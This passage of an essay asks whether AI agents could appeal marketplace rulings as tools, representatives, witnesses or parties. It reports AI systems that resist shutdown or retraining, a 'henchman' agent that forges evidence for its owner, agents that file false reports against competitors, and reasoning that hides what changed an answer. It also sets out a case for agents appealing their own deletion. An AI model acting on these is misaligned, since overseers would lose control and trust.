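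American law doesn't generally oblige a company to help its competitors, so most of this would need new legislation. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission could already act against a platform that sells subscriptions while secretly blocking subscribers' agents, because the secrecy may deceive customers. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, a bill on agents' access, on 29 June 2026.

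None of the three principles provides a right of appeal. A marketplace could publish a policy that cites fraud and still block the wrong agent. The user would then need someone with the power to ask for the evidence and lift the block.

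## Should an AI agent have standing to contest a ruling?

If a marketplace sets up an appeal, it has to say who may use it. Standing is the recognised entitlement to bring a challenge. Under most of the procedures described so far the lamp firm's owner has it, as the account holder, and her selling agent, number 4471, does not. People who want agents to have a larger role could mean quite different things. An agent might be:

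- a tool, so that only its principal may contest a ruling;
- a representative, which may file an appeal on its principal's behalf;
- a witness, which reviewers should hear because it may hold facts that nobody else has;
- a party, which may contest a ruling in its own interest.

A marketplace could accept agents as representatives and witnesses without accepting them as parties.

### The agent as a tool

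On this view, the owner reads the ruling, finds the collection receipts and files the appeal, and her agent has no standing. She lost the customers, she agreed to the marketplace's terms and, unlike the agent, she can pay a bond or be penalized for forging a receipt. The marketplace also avoids having to decide whether agent 4471 is still the same agent after the firm replaces its model. The owner can still submit the agent's logs as evidence.

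Some lawyers would make AI agents directly answerable to the law, which seems to challenge this view. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law impose duties on capable AI agents. An agent working for a government, for example, would have to refuse an illegal order. The law would attribute the actions of such an agent, which they call a "legal actor", to the agent itself and could judge whether those actions broke its duties. If agent 4471 had its own duty not to mislead buyers, a ruling that it had misled them would be a ruling about the agent.

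O'Keefe and colleagues think an AI agent could have legal duties without having any rights. Young children, people in comas and, in some places, rivers have legal protection although the law demands little or nothing of them. An agent could be in the reverse position, because having a duty depends on being able to reason about the law and adjust its behaviour. They use the same point against the objection that an AI system is only a tool. We blame the stabber and not the knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so, even if it had no right of appeal.

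The only earlier examples O'Keefe and colleagues know of people with legal duties but no rights are enslaved people, and they mention slavery for completeness while rejecting it as a model. Since abolition, they suggest, the law has recognised that every natural being able to respond to legal reasoning, which means every human, also has rights. An AI agent with duties but no rights would break that pattern. Denying it rights wrongs nobody if it has no interests, but if it does, the comparison with slavery becomes hard to avoid. They leave the question open, and add that people may be strongly tempted to grant agents rights once agents matter economically, whatever the moral case.

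The hardest case for the tool view is an owner who lies about her instructions, which is a problem regardless of the agent's interests. Suppose she learned that she couldn't dispatch within 24 hours, told the agent to promise it anyway, and now tells the marketplace that the agent made up the promise. The agent's record of her instruction would settle the matter, but she has no reason to submit it. A marketplace that hears only from principals would blame the software and might clear the firm once she had replaced the agent.

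### The agent as a representative

Firms already contest decisions through employees, accountants and lawyers, and Pattison and colleagues' delegation principle would let a user do through an agent what she may do herself. A representative agent could notice the label within minutes, ask the courier for its collection log and file the appeal while the owner slept. This would help a small firm that sells on a dozen marketplaces, each with its own form. The owner could set limits in advance, for example that the agent may contest any label and stake up to 200 on bonds but must ask her before accepting a settlement.

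How far reviewers could trust such an agent depends on whether it would break the law for its principal. *Law-Following AI* calls an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to her instructions. A loyal agent may be law-following, in which case it refuses to break the law for her, or it may be an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves her interests. A henchman obeys the law when breaking it would do her more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. It would file an honest appeal if the receipts were genuine, but it would also forge receipts if it expected to get away with it.

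Easy forgery would weaken the bond that earlier kept deceptive sellers from appealing. A bond of 100 worked because those sellers won only 20% of the time. If forged receipts raised that to 60%, appealing a label that costs 100 would gain them 20 on average, even counting the risk of losing the bond. Assuming that every failed appeal exposes the forgery, the marketplace would need to add a penalty of more than 50 to make such appeals unprofitable. The penalty has to fall on the principal, who has money to lose. It should also influence the henchman, which cares only about its principal's interests and so has a reason to avoid getting her fined.

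An agent with divided loyalties makes a worse representative than a dishonest one, because the owner may not notice the problem. Suppose the marketplace gives sellers a free selling agent that it also controls. If the owner asks this agent to appeal, it has to act for her against its own supplier, a conflict that would normally lead a human lawyer to decline the case. Or suppose agent 4471 writes a misleading listing by mistake, then drafts an appeal that blames the courier. The owner should be able to appoint a different agent for the appeal, and if two agents file conflicting papers, the marketplace should ask her which one represents the firm.

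### The agent as a witness

If agent 4471 has run the shop alone for a month, it may hold the courier's collection messages, the times it booked each pickup, and the instructions it received about the listing. The owner may not know that the messages exist. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that a classification institution must let people present facts that they know and the institution doesn't, and an agent can hold such facts as easily as a person. Under the witness view, a reviewer would ask the agent for this material whether or not the owner thought of sending it.

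This reason for hearing the agent applies only when it has something to add. A copy of its log is often as useful as its testimony, or more useful. In experiments with planted hints, models' written reasoning often omitted what changed their answers, so agent 4471's account of why it wrote "dispatched within 24 hours" would be weak evidence. A time-stamped message from the courier is much stronger, and the reviewer can confirm it with a phone call. Testimony against other agents needs even more checking, because Ye and Steinhardt's badly trained agents filed many false reports against competitors.

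The witness view is harder to apply when the evidence hurts the principal, as it would if the owner had ordered the false promise. If agents must answer reviewers' questions, dishonest sellers will avoid agents that keep records, and honest ones may worry about exposing their prices and suppliers. If agents may refuse, reviewers will mostly see logs that help the firm. A duty to follow the law wouldn't necessarily solve this, because an agent could refuse to commit a crime without volunteering evidence of one. The marketplace's terms could let only the reviewer see the agent's records of the disputed orders during an appeal, and leave the label in place if the firm withholds them.

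### If boycotts come to depend on agents

Hadfield and Weingast's boycott game suggests another reason to hear agents, though only in certain conditions. They hold that the common rules must be "universal", meaning that the rules must address the interests of each buyer whose participation is necessary for an effective boycott. They add a third buyer, C, to the original two, A and B. If A and B can still deter the seller without C, the rules need not protect C. For example, A and B might belong to an elite and C might be a peasant, and the rules could count cheating as wrongful only when the victim was A or B. But if the seller might trade with any two of the three in the next round, the boycott needs C too, so the rules must cover C's interests.

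AI agents could move from the peasant's position to that of a necessary enforcer. Hadfield and colleagues want agents to help with this enforcement, for instance by refusing to deal with businesses that flout the law, because replacing human traders with indifferent agents would weaken everyone's incentive to comply. In the earlier example, cheating saved the seller 48 and a full boycott cost it 93.6. If AI agents keep buying during the boycott, the seller's loss shrinks in proportion to their share of orders, and once that share exceeds about 49%, the remaining buyers can no longer deter the seller from cheating.

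Whether agents would then need a hearing depends on who decides that they boycott. If a buying agent's owner decides, she is the enforcer whose confidence in the rules matters. If a developer sets the behaviour of millions of agents, the marketplace has to satisfy the developer. The argument applies to the agent itself only if the agent judges whether the rules are worth enforcing. Even then, it would be heard mainly as a buyer complaining about sellers, which doesn't help agent 4471 unless other traders need its cooperation too. Rules that cover agents might still require larger bonds from them than from humans, or give them slower appeals. Hadfield and Weingast say that a set of rules can be universal in their sense and still apply different rules to people in similar situations.

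This argument is about what would keep a system of rules stable, not what would be just. The peasant loses as much to a cheating seller as the elite buyers do, and the rules can ignore her only because nobody needs her help to punish cheats. Hadfield and Weingast note that their result doesn't rule out such an arrangement, but they don't defend it. By the same reasoning, agents would gain a hearing as their power to withhold cooperation grew, and lose it if people found another way to punish cheats, even if the marketplace treated them the same as before. Anyone who thinks the peasant or an agent deserves a hearing even when nobody needs their help must make a different argument.

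### The agent as a party

One such argument is that some AI systems may have interests of their own that matter morally. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this possibility and cite *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, by the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long. The paper argues that people owe some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. If a label leads the firm to delete agent 4471, and deletion might harm it, then someone arguably owes it a hearing for its own sake.

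Courts have sometimes required an entity to be able to bear duties before it can have rights. Chimpanzees certainly feel pain, but in 2014 a New York appeal court refused to treat one as a legal person because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties or be held accountable for what they do. An AI agent that can read and follow a rule may pass this test even if it feels nothing. The public seems unconvinced that the ability to feel is enough for standing. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults about AI that could feel pleasure and pain. Only about a third would ever grant it standing to sue, the lowest share for any group in the survey, which included animals, corporations and people not yet born.

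The main objection is that nobody knows whether today's systems have experiences, or what would be good for them if they did. A label that drives away the firm's customers might harm agent 4471 badly or not at all. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this uncertainty makes welfare a poor foundation for AI rights, because a mistaken theory of consciousness could lead people to deny rights to beings that suffer. They also doubt that humans would be kind enough to grant rights that required human sacrifices, and cite factory farming as evidence. Their own argument for rights depends only on how AI systems behave.

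Salib and Goldstein have in mind future systems that are at least as capable as humans and pursue goals their makers didn't intend. A company would want to shut down or reprogram such a system, and the system would want to prevent that. They give the conflict illustrative payoffs. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. A treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

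Courts can enforce small bargains, though, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 available from attacking. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over injuries to them. They add that a right to enforce contracts requires a right to due process, at least in disputes about contracts, property and injuries.

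The best argument for treating an agent as a party applies to agents that own property and make contracts. Suppose agent 4471 sold lamps on its own account and paid for its own computing power out of the profits. If the marketplace could brand it a cheat without a hearing, its contracts would be worth little, and it would have less reason to keep trading peacefully. Property would also make sanctions more effective. Salib and Goldstein argue that threats hardly deter a system that already expects its owner to turn it off, whereas an agent with savings and customers has something to lose. They don't think a right against arbitrary shutdown would reduce conflict by itself, because humans would lose what the AI gained and could later take the right back. But they do want AI systems to be able to sue anyone who deliberately destroys them, to support the right to trade.

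The arithmetic counts a gain in the thousandth trade as highly as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting future gains would generally just increase the number of trades required. But with discounting, even endless trade may not be enough. If each round is worth a fixed fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth at most 3/(1 − δ) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With the discount factor of 0.9 used for the lamp buyers, endless trade would be worth 30. The payoffs are only illustrative, and real trades might be worth far more compared with what an attack could win, but the argument still needs either very patient traders or very profitable trade.

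The argument also depends on humans having something to sell. An AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, because its computing time would be worth more on other tasks. A system short of energy would have no reason to hire people, since they use energy too, and Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would then stop protecting humans. Even when trade would benefit both sides, mutual attack remains a stable outcome if each side expects the other to attack.

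Agent 4471 in the example isn't the sort of system they describe. It owns nothing, has no trade of its own and sells lamps because the firm told it to. Under their argument, it would have standing only if the law first allowed it to have contracts and property that a ruling could damage.

### What developers let a model object to

Developers have written rules about how a model should behave when it disagrees. O'Keefe and colleagues cite earlier versions of these rules on obeying the law. Anthropic's 2023 constitution steered its model Claude away from illegal activity, and OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec required models to comply with applicable laws. O'Keefe and colleagues add that it is unclear how well the deployed systems comply.

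Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should speak up when a user's instruction seems to work against what the user wants, and then respect the user's decision. Versions from late 2025 also bar a model from pursuing its own preservation or appointing itself an enforcer of law or morality. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 gives Claude more room to dissent. Claude may raise concerns in the conversation, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation, or decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would. It may not express disagreement through deception or sabotage, or by resisting shutdown or retraining.

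These rules mainly cover disagreement with the people a model works for, whereas the marketplace's ruling comes from an outsider. They seem to fit the representative view well, because an agent that appeals at its owner's request is doing its job. An agent that fought its label against her wishes to avoid replacement would break OpenAI's rule on self-preservation. The ban on self-appointed enforcers also affects the argument about boycotts, because an agent that follows it would join a boycott on the instructions of a principal or developer, so that person or company would be the enforcer the marketplace needs to satisfy. Neither document gives a model a way to appeal to anyone independent of its developer.

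### Floods, persuasion and blame

People who would keep agents out of appeals worry first that agents would file too many. If each appeal takes ten minutes, a limit of one appeal per ruling means that sellers' appeals would never need more than 61 reviewers, the number it would take to check every flag. The limit fails if one operator can run 1,000 copies of an agent and appeal for each, which would occupy one reviewer for about 21 working days. The marketplace should therefore count appeals by principal and decide identical cases together. An agent with no principal would be harder to limit, which is another reason to agree with Salib and Goldstein that AI systems shouldn't have a right to copy themselves.

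Agents may also argue better than reviewers can judge. A reviewer reading a fluent brief is in a similar position to the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, who relied more on a language model's answers when it explained them. The harm is greater if fluency helps false claims as much as true ones, because a bond works only if honest parties win more often than dishonest ones.

The marketplace could ask for documents and a short statement instead of a long brief, and have reviewers check with the courier before they read any argument. It could also have another agent argue for keeping the label, since seeing both sides reduced overreliance in Si and colleagues' fact-checking study. These measures should work better in a dispute over a collection date than in one over whether a listing "misleads", because a courier can't settle that question. Large sellers can already pay lawyers to argue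 for them, and an agent would give the lamp firm some of the same help.

Another worry is that principals will use their agents to avoid responsibility. Critics have objected that describing software as an actor obscures the people who direct it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and principals should have to ensure that their agents follow the law. They also argue that if agents had no duties of their own, people could hand important work to actors with fewer duties than a human in the same job. An appeals procedure can likewise hold whoever benefits from a reversal responsible for what the agent files.

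Holding someone accountable for cheating is harder if the agent is a party in its own right. An owner could give an agent a small balance, let it cheat, and abandon it once it was classified as a cheater. Companies with few assets cause the same problem, and Salib and Goldstein cite companies as the existing example of non-human actors with contract and property rights. A marketplace could require a deposit or insurance from any agent that trades without a principal.

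The last worry is that appeals by agents would erode human authority. Being able to challenge a ruling is different from having a say over the rule. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with non-citizens, who can't vote in federal elections but whose contracts American courts enforce. Appeals can still change rules indirectly if the marketplace adds successful ones to the classifier's rule text. Thousands of agents built on one model might all read "dispatched" in the same convenient way and bring cases until that reading became the rule. A person who maintains the rule should decide which reversals become precedents, and should know how many of the cases came from agents running the same model. Salib and Goldstein also oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems, because people need to judge what those systems can do. The marketplace could similarly require an agent that asks for a reversal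 to open its records of the disputed conduct.

### Where the four views give different results

The views mostly agree about the lamp firm's original dispute, in which the owner is available, honest and keen to appeal. They differ when she is absent, dishonest or no longer interested:

| Situation | Tool | Representative | Witness | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The depot scans are wrong and the owner wants to appeal | She appeals | Agent can appeal for her | She appeals; the agent's courier messages also count | She or the agent can appeal |
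| The scans are wrong, but she is in hospital until the deadline passes | No appeal | Agent appeals if she authorised it beforehand | No appeal unless someone else opens a case | Agent appeals for itself |
| She ordered the false promise and blames the agent | Her account may stand | Agent has to repeat her account or withdraw | Agent's record of her order counts against her | Agent contests the blame |
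| She closes the firm, and the label will lead to the agent's deletion | No appeal | No appeal | No appeal unless someone else opens a case | Agent appeals for itself |

The hospital case is easy to fix. Letting agents file under written authority adds little burden for the marketplace, provided the owner remains answerable for the filing. When an owner blames the agent, the marketplace needs the agent's records more than it needs to give the agent a right to complain. A marketplace that accepted agents as representatives and required their records as evidence would therefore deal with the first three situations without deciding whether an agent has interests.

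It would do nothing in the fourth. If agent 4471 has no interests, failing to hear its appeal wrongs nobody, although a false label might still mislead people about other agents that run the same model. If it does have interests, it has no remedy under any other view for what may be the most serious consequence in the table. The marketplace could keep the agent's model, memory and records for a period instead of deleting them. This would cost far less than a hearing and let someone reopen the case if the evidence about such systems changed.
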